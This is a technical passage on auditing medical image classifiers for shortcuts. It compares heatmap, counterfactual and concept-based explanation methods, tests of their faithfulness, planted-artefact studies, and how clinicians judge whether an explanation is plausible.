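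SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players. It credits each region with the change in the score when that region is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the regions one at a time. In the example, the first mark to appear raises the score by 0.8 and the other adds nothing. Each mark comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.4. The exact calculation requires a score for every combination of visible regions. Twenty regions have more than a million combinations, so the software approximates the result.

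LIME and SHAP both assume that covering a region only removes information, but the cover itself may also affect the model's output. Blake and colleagues suspected that this problem is worse for brain scans, which vary much less than ordinary photographs, because a model trained on them may be oversensitive to an unfamiliar patch. They compared five tools, at mostly default settings, on 1,252 slices in which a classifier had correctly found a tumour. They measured how far each explanation overlapped the tumour outline drawn by a radiologist, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. LIME averaged 0.16, SHAP 0.27 and Grad-CAM 0.33. The researchers' own tool, ReX, scored highest at 0.42. These scores measure plausibility, so a low one could reflect a poor tool or a model that used something other than the tumour.

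Different tools can also disagree about the same model. Chapagai and colleagues measured how concentrated each tool's map was on the chest. For their convolutional network, the Grad-CAM and SHAP results were similar (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), while the LIME results agreed only weakly with either (0.06 to 0.45). An auditor who tries several tools and keeps the most sensible-looking map is selecting for plausibility.

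None of these tools is well suited to finding a fault that is spread across the whole image. If a model recognises a scanner by the sharpness of its images, hiding one region leaves the sharpness visible everywhere else. Occlusion then shows almost no effect, and SHAP spreads small attributions across the whole image.

### How a generator makes a counterfactual image

A counterfactual image is a copy of an image altered just enough to change the model's answer. Comparing it with the original can show what kind of change mattered as well as where. If a classifier relies on the tint of a stain, a heatmap can only highlight the tissue, whereas a counterfactual can show that changing the tissue from purple to pink changes the answer.

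Drawing such an image usually requires a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes MoPaDi, a system that works on tiles, small squares cut from images of tissue slides. Its generator is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step.

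1. The researchers train an encoder, which summarises each tile as 512 numbers, together with a diffusion model that uses those numbers as a guide when it redraws the tile.
2. They train a classifier to predict the diagnosis from the 512 numbers.
3. For a chosen tile, they calculate which change to the numbers would raise the score of the other diagnosis fastest, and shift the numbers a little that way.
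4. The diffusion model redraws the tile from the shifted numbers. It starts from the noise pattern that would have reproduced the original, so most unrelated detail survives.

Larger shifts give a series of images that gradually move towards the other diagnosis. In one experiment, the classifier predicted whether a bowel cancer had microsatellite instability, a consequence of faulty DNA repair. Many redrawn tiles changed in colour as well as structure, which revealed differences between the centres that prepared the slides.

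A colour change in the picture doesn't prove that the classifier used colour. To find out, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids of each pair of tiles, one with the original structure and the new colours, the other with the original colours and the new structure. They ran the classifier on both and divided the change in its raw score between colour and structure, using the same rule as SHAP. Across 108 test patients, shifting tiles towards instability raised the score by a median of 8.9. Structure accounted for a median of 7.4 and colour for 1.1.

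The classifier therefore responded mainly to structure and less to the stain. This split is approximate because the software that swaps colours cannot separate them perfectly from structure. The classifier was also mediocre, with a mean AUROC of 0.73, so the result is weak evidence about stronger classifiers.

MoPaDi's classifier takes the encoder's output as its input. Explaining a classifier that already exists requires a different method, such as the one Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) use in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*. They add noise to a photograph of a retina, then remove it with a separately trained diffusion model. At every step, the classifier's gradient moves the picture towards the chosen diagnosis, and a penalty keeps it close to the original.

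An ordinary classifier may change its answer after alterations too small to see, so a counterfactual made with its gradients can look just like the original image. The researchers therefore trained a second classifier to resist tiny alterations and used its gradients, keeping them within a fixed angle of the first classifier's. This makes the changes visible, but the resulting image partly reflects the second classifier.

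### Changes that come from the generator

A generator can also change features that the classifier does not use. For example, if most of the diseased retinas in the generator's training data came from a camera that takes darker pictures, the generator may darken an image when it adds signs of disease, even if the classifier ignores brightness. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator, are prone to this because they mix patient attributes with camera type and illumination.

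A generator can also leave out a feature that the classifier relies on. If its training images contained no rulers, it cannot draw one, so its pictures will not reveal a classifier's reliance on rulers. Realistic pictures do not rule out such errors. In the MoPaDi study, pathologists and a trainee mistook 41.7% of the generated tiles for real ones. This shows that the generator draws convincing tissue, but not that the classifier relied on what changed.

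Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that using a generator means explaining one opaque model with another. Their alternative, which has no generator, starts with ReX, a tool that masks parts of an image in many combinations to find a small set of pixels that is enough for the model to give the same answer when everything else is masked. The researchers run ReX in advance on images that the model classifies as diseased.

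For an image classified as healthy, the method finds the most similar diseased image and looks up the set of pixels that mattered to the classifier in that image. It places a small rectangle at the matching location on the healthy image and moves the pixel values inside it step by step towards the values in that set. If the classification doesn't change within a fixed limit, the method tries a larger rectangle. Every change can therefore be traced to pixels that mattered to this classifier.

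They tested the method on 560 brain-scan slices and 277 skin images that classifiers had called negative. A counterfactual counted as a success only if it changed the classifier's answer and stayed within a set distance of the original image. At strict distance limits, the best version succeeded on 85% of the brain slices and 67% of the skin images, ahead of both MoPaDi and a GAN. At looser limits, the generators overtook it on the skin images. The comparison favours a method built to make small edits, but it exposed a real weakness in the GAN. The GAN's counterfactuals closely resembled one another whatever image it started from, apparently because it had learned one standard transformation that changed the classifier's answer.

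Editing pixels inside a rectangle is better for showing localised faults than faults that cover the whole image, such as a tint or a blur. The edited patch may also not look like any disease. Kelly and colleagues consider this useful in an audit, because it shows that a medically meaningless change can reverse the diagnosis.

### Models readable by construction

The pneumonia model needed no separate explanation because it calculated risk directly from curves that doctors could inspect. Image models are harder to inspect this way because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Attri-Net, one of the models that Sun and colleagues tested, uses a neural network to generate a map for each disease, then feeds the maps into logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. Its final decision depends only on the maps, so any shortcut must act through them. But a viewer cannot see why the network marked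 one area and not another.

### Concept directions and training examples

Two other methods do not produce a map. The first, TCAV, tests a property that the auditor names in advance, such as "has a ruler". The auditor collects images with and without rulers and finds the direction in the network's internal activations that best separates them, called a concept direction. TCAV then measures how often a small move in that direction raises the score for a diagnosis. It can test for a diffuse property such as blur, but only if someone has thought of it and gathered examples.

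The other method ranks the training images by how much each influenced a prediction. If the most influential images for a new X-ray all carry the same hospital tag, the model may be relying on the tag. The auditor still has to notice what the images have in common.

### Tests before a clinician sees it

Before a clinician sees an explanation, developers should check that it depends on what the model has learned. *When Explanations Lie* describes a set of such tests for heatmaps.

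| Test | What to do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | Replace the model's learned weights with random ones | The map changes |
| Label randomisation | Train a model on shuffled diagnoses | Its map differs from the original model's |
| Deletion | Remove the highest-ranked pixels first | The score falls quickly |
| Stability | Alter the image slightly | The map stays much the same if the answer does |
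| Planted artefact | Train a model to rely on a known marker | The map highlights the marker |

Weight randomisation is the most basic of these. A network with random weights has learned nothing about disease, so a map that stays the same when the weights are randomised must be responding to the image alone. Such a map can still look anatomical, because ribs and heart borders have strong edges. Earlier research cited by Chapagai and colleagues found that some kinds of map barely change under this test.

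Their own Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation test. After they randomised only the final layer, the correlation between the old and new maps averaged 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. Grad-CAM explained the transformer poorly, though, and agreed little with LIME or SHAP there. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the learned weights, not that those weights encode medical knowledge, because the model learns shortcuts too.

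Counterfactual images also need checking. Redrawing an image without changing the numbers that encode it should not change the model's answer. If a counterfactual image differs from the original in several ways, developers should apply the changes one at a time, as the MoPaDi study did with colour and structure.

### Whether explanations reveal planted faults

The planted-artefact test also lets researchers compare explanation methods, because they know what the right explanation is. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty.

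To confirm that a model relied on the artefact, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the artefact's class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% switched. A sound model had to stay below 10% for every artefact and every class.

They then compared explanations from faulty and sound models. When they knew the artefact and explained the models' predictions on images that contained it, gradient maps and concept directions could detect the tag and the stripes but did less well with the blur. When they explained predictions only on ordinary images, as an auditor unaware of the artefact might, none of the methods reliably separated faulty models from sound ones. Gradient maps also raised false alarms by highlighting artefacts that the model did not use.

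Some of the failure on ordinary images is unavoidable, because a faithful heatmap cannot highlight a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise auditors to generate explanations for images that contain the suspected artefact, and for the class associated with that artefact.

They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions, then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one group about possible artefacts. Only concept scores helped people identify the faulty models, and only when people had been warned and the artefacts were visible. The participants were not clinicians judging X-rays, so the experiment is indirect evidence about medicine, but it shows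 that a clue in an explanation is of little use if people overlook it.

Sun and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with their chest X-rays, to which they had added a hospital tag, bright lines or a blocked-out strip. They measured what share of the artefact's pixels fell within the top 10% of each map, and whether the map changed when they added the artefact. Each measurement used at most 100 images, all chosen because the artefact reversed the model's answer.

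They tested Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual method on a standard network, and compared them with Attri-Net. SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP found the tag very well but had trouble with the lines, perhaps because its superpixels cover a small compact object more easily than a thin one. Only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way people could easily interpret. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the artefact, so its maps were useless for this purpose.

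The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Adebayo and colleagues tested four gradient methods but no version of SHAP, and Sun and colleagues also found gradient methods weak. Sun and colleagues scored the maps by computer, using the artefact's known position. Their results show that SHAP can mark a fault, but not whether a person who didn't know about the tag would have noticed it.

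Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated those two questions. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on images of simple shapes. They then trained a program to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested the program on models not used in its training. Guessing would be right half the time. With heatmaps, the program was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image. With influential training images, it was right 89%, 88% and 80% of the time, respectively.

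The explanations therefore contained information about the fault, even though the researchers judge that people would often be unable to see it. But the program was trained on labelled explanations from models with the same artefact, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault does not have those. The results on simple shapes also may not carry over to X-rays.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticised how Adebayo's group had scored heatmaps. They found that maps of pure noise got 0.965 on the score for known artefacts, compared with 1 for a perfect map. This criticism weakens the computed comparisons but does not affect the experiment with people.

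Overall, the evidence supports using explanations to check a specific suspicion on images that contain the suspected artefact. It gives much less support for expecting viewers to notice the fault unprompted. The choice of method therefore depends on the kind of fault the auditor suspects.

| Suspected fault | Explanation to try | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Small object, such as a tag or drain | SHAP, with Grad-CAM as a quick first look | The image must contain the object |
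| Thin lines | A readable model such as Attri-Net | Requires training a new classifier |
| Object that lowers the score, such as a plaster | A map that keeps negative values | Grad-CAM leaves it blank |
| Position of a body part | A series of counterfactual images | The generator may change other things too |
| Colour, brightness or texture | Counterfactual images, then a test of each change alone | The generator may have added the change |
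| Property the auditor can name and illustrate | Concept direction | Weaker for subtle properties such as blur |
| Misleading pattern in patient records | A model with readable curves | Someone must recognise the pattern as misleading |

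## How clinicians judge whether an explanation makes medical sense

Once an auditor has an explanation that could show a fault, someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether the explanation makes sense. Clinicians can rate or describe it directly. Alternatively, software can measure how well a heatmap matches a reference region, which is the area experts have marked as containing the finding.

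One set of outlined reference regions can be used for any number of models. But reference regions only work for findings with a definite location, and they are little help in judging a counterfactual image. Judging explanations directly takes more of the clinicians' time, but it can reveal features that nobody thought to outline.

### Measuring the match with a reference region

Researchers use several measures, and the same heatmap can do well on one and badly on another.

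- The pointing game takes the single brightest pixel of the heatmap and checks whether it lies inside the reference region. The hit rate is the share of images in which it does.
- Intersection over union turns the heatmap into an outline by keeping only values above a cut-off. It then divides the area that the two outlines share by the area that they cover together. If the heatmap marks 300 pixels, the region has 200 and they share 100, they cover 400 together and the score is 0.25.
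- The share of attribution inside the region adds up the heatmap's values there and divides by the total for the whole image. It needs no cut-off, but it makes sense only for heatmaps without negative values.
- Anatomical enrichment divides that share by the share of the image that the region covers.

If R(p) is the heatmap's value at pixel p, G is the reference region and the image has N pixels, then

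share inside = Σ R(p) over G / Σ R(p) over the whole image

enrichment = share inside / (pixels in G / N)

Suppose 62% of the attribution falls on the lungs, and the lungs cover 40% of the image. The enrichment is 0.62/0.40 = 1.55. A heatmap spread evenly over the image would score 1, so this one favours the lungs only moderately, even though most of the attribution falls on them. If the lungs covered 80% of the image, the same 62% would give an enrichment of 0.78, which is lower than an even spread would score.

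The maximum enrichment depends on the size of the region. It is 2.5 for a region covering 40% of the image and 50 for one covering 2%. An auditor can therefore use enrichment to compare two models on the same region, but not to compare scores for a large organ and a small nodule.

The pointing game checks only one pixel, so a heatmap can pass with most of its highlighting on a hospital's metal token. Intersection over union can be too strict, because it gives a low score to a heatmap that is centred correctly but too coarse to follow the region's outline. All four measures treat everything inside the region alike, so if the region is the whole lung, highlighting on a drain that crosses the lung counts as a success.

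### Heatmaps and radiologists on chest X-rays

In 2022, researchers compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as reference regions. Three others outlined the same X-rays independently, which showed how closely one group of experts matches another. That comparison is needed to judge whether a heatmap's overlap with the reference of, say, 0.3 is poor or about as good as experts achieve.

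Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference regions was on average 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76%. Grad-CAM matched the reference regions better than the second group did for two findings, consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Experts presumably disagree a good deal about where these findings begin and end.

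The result was oddest for tubes, wires and other support devices. The network detected them very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest pixel landed on the device in only 36% of films. The researchers could not tell whether the heatmap was too coarse to follow a thin object or the network was using something that tends to accompany devices.

In the study, heatmaps matched large, compact findings better than small or irregular ones. A low score on a small nodule is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a shortcut, because the same heatmap method would probably score low there on a sound model too. The main comparison also covered only films that contained the finding, so it left out false alarms, where a shortcut may be easiest to see.

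### Seven radiologists and five muscle scans

The reference regions used to check a heatmap depend on who draws them. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise a group of genetic muscle diseases on MRI scans. It correctly classified about 95% of images from patients it had not trained on. A senior radiologist had outlined the diseased muscle in only five images. On average, 30% of the heatmap's attribution fell inside those outlines (range 6% to 80%).

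Seven other radiologists, with one to nine years of experience, then outlined the same five images. For the image on which the heatmap had scored 80%, the share of attribution inside their outlines was 84%, 67%, 64%, 61%, 46%, 2% and 0%. The heatmap was the same each time, so an audit based on one radiologist's outlines could have passed or failed it depending on which radiologist drew them.

When the seven judged the heatmaps directly, a few called individual maps meaningful or fairly useful, but most comments were critical. The radiologists complained that some maps highlighted areas outside the relevant muscle, some were too generic and others covered too little. One had expected the highlighting to be more symmetrical. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

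The heatmaps may not have shown what the network used, so this verdict should not be counted against it. The researchers ran a deletion test, blurring each image in steps, once starting with the most highlighted pixels and once with the least highlighted. They measured the average gap between the two score curves on a scale from −1 to 1. A faithful heatmap should give a clearly positive gap, but for the muscle scans the gap averaged 0.002. Individual images ranged from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the heatmaps were informative in some cases and misleading in others.

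The radiologists had good reason to reject the heatmaps. Whether the network was looking at the wrong muscle remained unknown.

### Agreement that did not carry over to other eye clinics

Some diseases, such as glaucoma, have no region that an expert could outline. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors diagnose it from several tests and the patient's history. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) therefore compared heatmaps with general medical knowledge about where the damage appears. The optic nerve appears as a disc in photographs of the retina. Early glaucoma thins the disc's rim mostly in the lower and upper sectors of the temporal side (the side nearest the temple), and later glaucoma thins it along that whole side.

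The researchers divided each photograph into six sectors of the disc plus everything outside it. They kept only the brightest parts of each heatmap, measured how much of them fell into each sector, and counted how often each sector ranked first. They trained 20 networks on images from their own collection and began with nine heatmap methods. They dropped two of the methods because these gave similar maps even for networks trained on partly scrambled diagnoses.

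For images that the networks classified as glaucoma, the results below show the percentage of heatmaps in which each sector ranked first, averaged over networks and methods.

| Test images | Temporal | Lower temporal | Upper temporal | Nasal | Outside the disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own | 23 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 17 |
| REFUGE | 22 | 14 | 7 | 18 | 24 |
| DRISHTI-GS1 | 26 | 13 | 10 | 22 | 15 |
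| G1020 | 25 | 11 | 7 | 17 | 28 |

On the researchers' own images, the temporal and lower temporal sectors ranked first and second, which roughly fits the medical criteria. On the three outside collections, the lower temporal sector fell to fourth, behind the nasal sector and the area outside the disc. The networks were also less accurate there. The best network of each design averaged 93% to 97% for sensitivity and specificity on the researchers' own images, but was close to chance on G1020. Sigut and colleagues suspect that a network that generalises poorly also loses its agreement with medical criteria.

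The agreement was weak to begin with. If the seven areas were equal in size, each would come first about 14% of the time by chance, and the lower temporal sector came first only 17% of the time. The areas also differ in size, and the measure, unlike enrichment, does not correct for this, so larger areas have an advantage. Still, the order of the sectors changed with the source of the images, so a plausibility check at one hospital may not hold at another.

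When an explanation highlights areas outside the disc, the network may be using real evidence that the six sectors leave out. Sigut and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks could still detect glaucoma, possibly by using nerve fibres elsewhere in the retina, as researchers hid a growing area around the disc.

### The dermatology audit

Heatmaps and sectors show which parts of an image influence a model, whereas dermatologists think in terms of features such as colour and pattern. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had dermatologists name the features that five skin-cancer classifiers relied on (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, 2023). The classifiers were meant to tell melanomas from harmless spots that resemble them. Two, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were publicly available phone apps. DeepDerm and ModelDerm came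 from academic research, and the fifth imitated the winner of a 2020 competition.

All five classifiers did poorly on the one test collection known to share no images with their training data. To find out what they were relying on, the researchers trained a separate image generator for each classifier on each of two image collections. One contained images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and the other contained ordinary photographs.

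For each original image, the generator produced two counterfactual versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing these two versions is safer than comparing either with the original. If the generator always smooths the skin slightly, for example, it does so in both versions, so nobody will mistake the smoothing for a feature the classifier uses. The researchers also changed the generator's training so that it did not reward altering features that had no effect on the classifier's output.

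Before the main review, the researchers discarded any pair whose two images fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold. Two dermatologists rejected images with visible drawing errors. The researchers kept an original only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers, so that the set was the same for each classifier. This left 192 originals with five pairs each, or 960 pairs in total.

The same two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, then worked through the pairs independently:

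1. They saw the two versions side by side, in random order and without knowing which classifier was involved or which version it had called malignant.
2. They chose the version that looked more like melanoma.
3. They listed every feature that differed and recorded which version had more of it. For the first 100 pairs they used their own words.
4. The researchers grouped these descriptions under standard names. "Skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", for instance, became one feature.
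5. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists chose from the standard names, but could still add new ones.

The researchers then counted how often each feature appeared more strongly in the malignant version than in the benign one, and how often the reverse was true. They assigned a feature a direction (malignant or benign) only if one count was at least twice the other. Finally, they compared the list with the dermatology literature and the opinion of two dermatologists.

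| Feature | Usual effect on the classifiers | Medical assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the lesion | Towards melanoma, with one exception | Sound |
| Irregular pigment network | Used by three classifiers on dermatoscope images | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion | Towards melanoma | Sound |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards melanoma, mainly in the competition-style model | Sound |
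| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | Debatable: may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair | Mostly towards benign on dermatoscope images | Debatable: may indicate the part of the body |
| Skin grooves | Towards benign in two classifiers | Debatable: may indicate body part, age or sun exposure |
| Redness of surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | Debatable: occurs with melanoma and with harmless spots |
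| Pink tint or other lighting change | Differs between classifiers | Almost certainly unsound |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma | Worrying: may reflect skin tone, lighting or camera settings |

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier. It usually pushed the answer towards malignant, which fits with dermatologists treating it as a warning sign. But on dermatoscope images, which ModelDerm had never trained on, darker pigment pushed ModelDerm's answer towards benign. A heatmap would have highlighted the lesion but not shown that the pigment was affecting the answer in the wrong direction.

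The effect of darker surrounding skin was strongest in the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. Because the generators could not separate skin tone from lighting, the audit did not prove that the classifiers would raise more false alarms in people with dark skin, but it gave developers a specific reason to test for this.

The researchers tested one finding directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images without changing anything else. A pinker tint moved DeepDerm's predictions toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had indicated. The largest shift lowered DeepDerm's score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had no reliable way to alter most of the other features in isolation, so the evidence for those is less direct.

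Agreement with the dermatologists was also a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma agreed with them most closely on which version looked malignant, but other classifiers made better predictions. Some of its errors were reasonable. Dark pigment and an irregular network caused one false alarm, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy in that case too.

An audit of this kind can find only what the reviewers can see and describe. A subtle change might strongly affect a classifier's output without either dermatologist noticing it. Features that were rare in the images, such as plasters, were unlikely to appear in the audit. The counts also measure how often a feature changed, not how much it affected the output.

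### Choices in a review protocol

These studies showed reviewers different information and combined the reviewers' answers in different ways. Such choices can determine the result, so an auditor should make them before anyone looks at an explanation.

If reviewers see the model's answer first, they may rate the answer instead of the explanation. In the earlier brain-tumour study, neurosurgeons gave higher plausibility scores when their final decision agreed with the model. The dermatology audit avoided this risk by hiding which version the classifier had called malignant. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues had radiologists outline the images before commenting on the heatmaps, so each radiologist had an independent opinion to compare the heatmaps with.

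Reviewers can't always be fully blinded when they judge heatmaps, because they have to know which diagnosis a map supports to decide whether the highlighted area is relevant. One compromise is to tell them the diagnosis but hide the model's confidence and whether the model was right. Reviewers should also see a fair sample of cases. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues chose maps across the full range of match scores so that their radiologists would not see only the best ones.

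The muscle scans show that one reviewer is too few, but the time reviewing takes limits how many can be used. The dermatologists needed about half an hour for 20 pairs, so 960 pairs would take each of them roughly 24 hours. None of these studies establishes an ideal number, but for a large audit, using two reviewers on every case and more on a smaller sample would at least show how much they disagree.

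*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, points out that a person's ability to judge an explanation depends on their background, and recommends taking this into account when collecting and assessing ratings. This also applies to images. A dermatologist can recognise an irregular pigment network, while a radiographer may be quicker to recognise a scanner setting. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a Google framework in which experts from several disciplines interpret the image changes together.

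When reviewers disagree about an explanation, averaging their scores can hide the disagreement. If half give it 0 out of 10 and half give it 10, the average is 5, a score no reviewer gave. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that ambiguous tasks can have several valid explanations, which should not all be judged against a single reference. An auditor can score a heatmap against each reviewer's outline separately and report the range, as the muscle study did. The auditor can also report how well the reviewers match one another.

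Some disagreements, however, are mistakes rather than valid alternative explanations, such as when a reviewer outlines the wrong muscle. Having reviewers discuss the cases on which they differ most can separate mistakes from real differences of opinion, provided that the auditor keeps their original answers. Otherwise, the most senior person may decide every case.

Radiologists often use the tissue around a lesion to judge what the lesion is. Lago and colleagues suggest grading the reference regions, from the lesion itself to the surrounding structures, and using eye-tracking to find out where radiologists look. But a larger region makes it easier for a heatmap to score well. Suppose 20% of a heatmap's attribution falls on a lesion covering 5% of the image, and 62% falls on a wider area that includes the lesion and covers 40%. Using the wider area roughly triples the share of attribution,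 but the enrichment (that share divided by the share of the image covered) falls from 4 to 1.55. Reporting results for both regions helps readers spot a poor heatmap that scores well only because context was defined too broadly. Known artefacts inside the wider area, such as drains, should not count as context.

Reviewers have to guess about features they don't recognise if a form offers only "plausible" and "implausible". In the dermatology audit, for example, the line between a weak clue and a fault was not obvious even within one team. The paper lists hair as debatable because it may indicate where on the body the lesion is. But Roxana Daneshjou, one of its authors, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that a classifier had incorrectly associated hairiness with the likelihood of melanoma.

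A third answer, "unfamiliar but possibly valid", keeps such features from counting for or against the model until someone tests them. One purpose of the Google framework is to find such features, and Lang and Cole-Lewis hope it will help uncover new signs of disease. An auditor can use the entry only if it is specific, so the reviewer should write down what the feature is, which way it moves the prediction, what medical reason there could be for it and what artefact could produce the same effect. "Odd colours" is too vague to lead to an experiment, so the reviewer might instead write "pinker skin moves the score towards benign; possibly the camera".

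### Whether plausibility should be a criterion at all

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue against using plausibility to measure the quality of an explanation. As Abbaspour Onari and colleagues summarise the argument, a correct explanation describes the model, whereas a correct diagnosis describes the patient. A radiologist's outline records how people recognise the disease, not how this particular network does, so it cannot be used to check whether an explanation of the network is correct.

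Scoring heatmaps by how well they match a clinician's expectations can conceal a fault in the model. Suppose the developers of the drain detector are choosing between two heatmap methods (the numbers are invented). The first is faithful to the model and puts 80% of its attribution on the drain and 10% on the collapsed lung. The second highlights strong edges whatever the model does, and puts 70% on the lung. Scored against a radiologist's outline of the lung, the second wins by 70% to 10%, so the developers adopt it. Clinicians then see sensible heatmaps from a model that only detects drains, and the fault becomes even harder to find if the developers adjust the method's settings to raise its score further.

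*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. It argues that people who ask for an explanation want to understand how the model decided and do not want to be persuaded that the decision was right, even when it was.

Some would drop plausibility as a criterion, but *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, keeps it because explanations that fit human expectations are easier to interpret and accept. Ease of interpretation is a fair aim, since a faithful heatmap is useless if nobody can read it. Acceptance is harder to defend as an aim in an audit, because auditors should reject a model that relies on a shortcut.

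A better case for plausibility is that it can help auditors judge the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), another review, reports a warning from earlier work that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model, not the explanation's faithfulness. This makes the check a poor way to choose an explanation method, but it suits auditors, who want to test the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that if a model uses the evidence people expect, a faithful explanation of it will also be plausible. So if a faithful explanation is implausible, the model is using other evidence, which may be a shortcut or a valid sign that clinicians don't know.

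The argument works only if faithfulness is tested first and the explanation method then stays fixed. Lago and colleagues instead recommend testing whether explanations are stable, then whether they are plausible, then whether they are faithful, and involving clinicians only if a method passes all three tests. This order saves clinicians' time and may suit an explanation feature meant for the bedside, which is what their framework addresses, but it would be a mistake in an audit. They give the example of a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background. A faithful heatmap would highlight that background, so it would fail the plausibility test and be removed before anyone checked its faithfulness.

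In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) used plausibility to choose between models. They trained seven types of network to tell the brain scans of people with schizophrenia from those of healthy people. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the networks, so it gave little reason to prefer one. Because the brain changes in schizophrenia are subtle and scattered, the researchers used the whole brain as the reference region. They allowed up to half of the attribution to fall outside the brain, though they were more lenient with the scans of healthy people, and rejected four types of network for exceeding this limit. They rejected a fifth because its heatmaps did not clearly differ between patients and healthy people.

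The selection relied on Grad-CAM, but the criteria did not include a test of whether its maps accurately showed what these networks relied on. The limit of one half also doesn't account for how much of each scan the brain fills. Even so, the comparison revealed a difference that accuracy had not, since a network that relies on the space around the head is unlikely to have learned much about schizophrenia. Both remaining networks highlighted mainly frontal regions, which fits earlier research on the disease. But the 1% of points that best separated patients from healthy people in one network's heatmaps did not overlap at all with the top 1% in the other's.

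## Searching a dataset for suspect reasoning and confirming it

Reviewing explanations one by one, as the dermatologists did in the skin-cancer audit, is too slow for a large collection. One public archive holds more than 25,000 skin images, and a shortcut may affect only a few hundred of them. Auditors therefore use software to sort the explanations into groups and inspect only a few images from each. If a group looks suspicious, they must then test by experiment whether the model relies on what its images share.

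### Grouping similar heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, a method for searching a dataset for suspect reasoning. It groups images by the evidence the model used, as shown by relevance propagation.

1. Choose one diagnosis and compute a heatmap for each of its images. If the images had several diagnoses, the groups might simply reflect those.
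2. Shrink the heatmaps, which saves time and makes small differences in position matter less.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of heatmaps is, and link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours.
4. Use the links to place the heatmaps as points in a space with few dimensions, where closely linked heatmaps lie near each other.
5. Run a standard clustering program on the points, and have a person look at images from each cluster.

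If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are two heatmaps written as lists of pixel values, a common measure of their similarity is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖Rᵢ − Rⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 as they diverge, at a rate set by σ. Let S be the table of similarities, with 0 for unlinked pairs, and let D be a table with each heatmap's total similarity on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Step 4 calculates L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix, and finds its eigenvectors, which are the vectors that L only rescales, and their eigenvalues, which are the rescaling factors. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues supply the coordinates of the points. If the heatmaps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups usually have some links, so an auditor looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump to larger ones.

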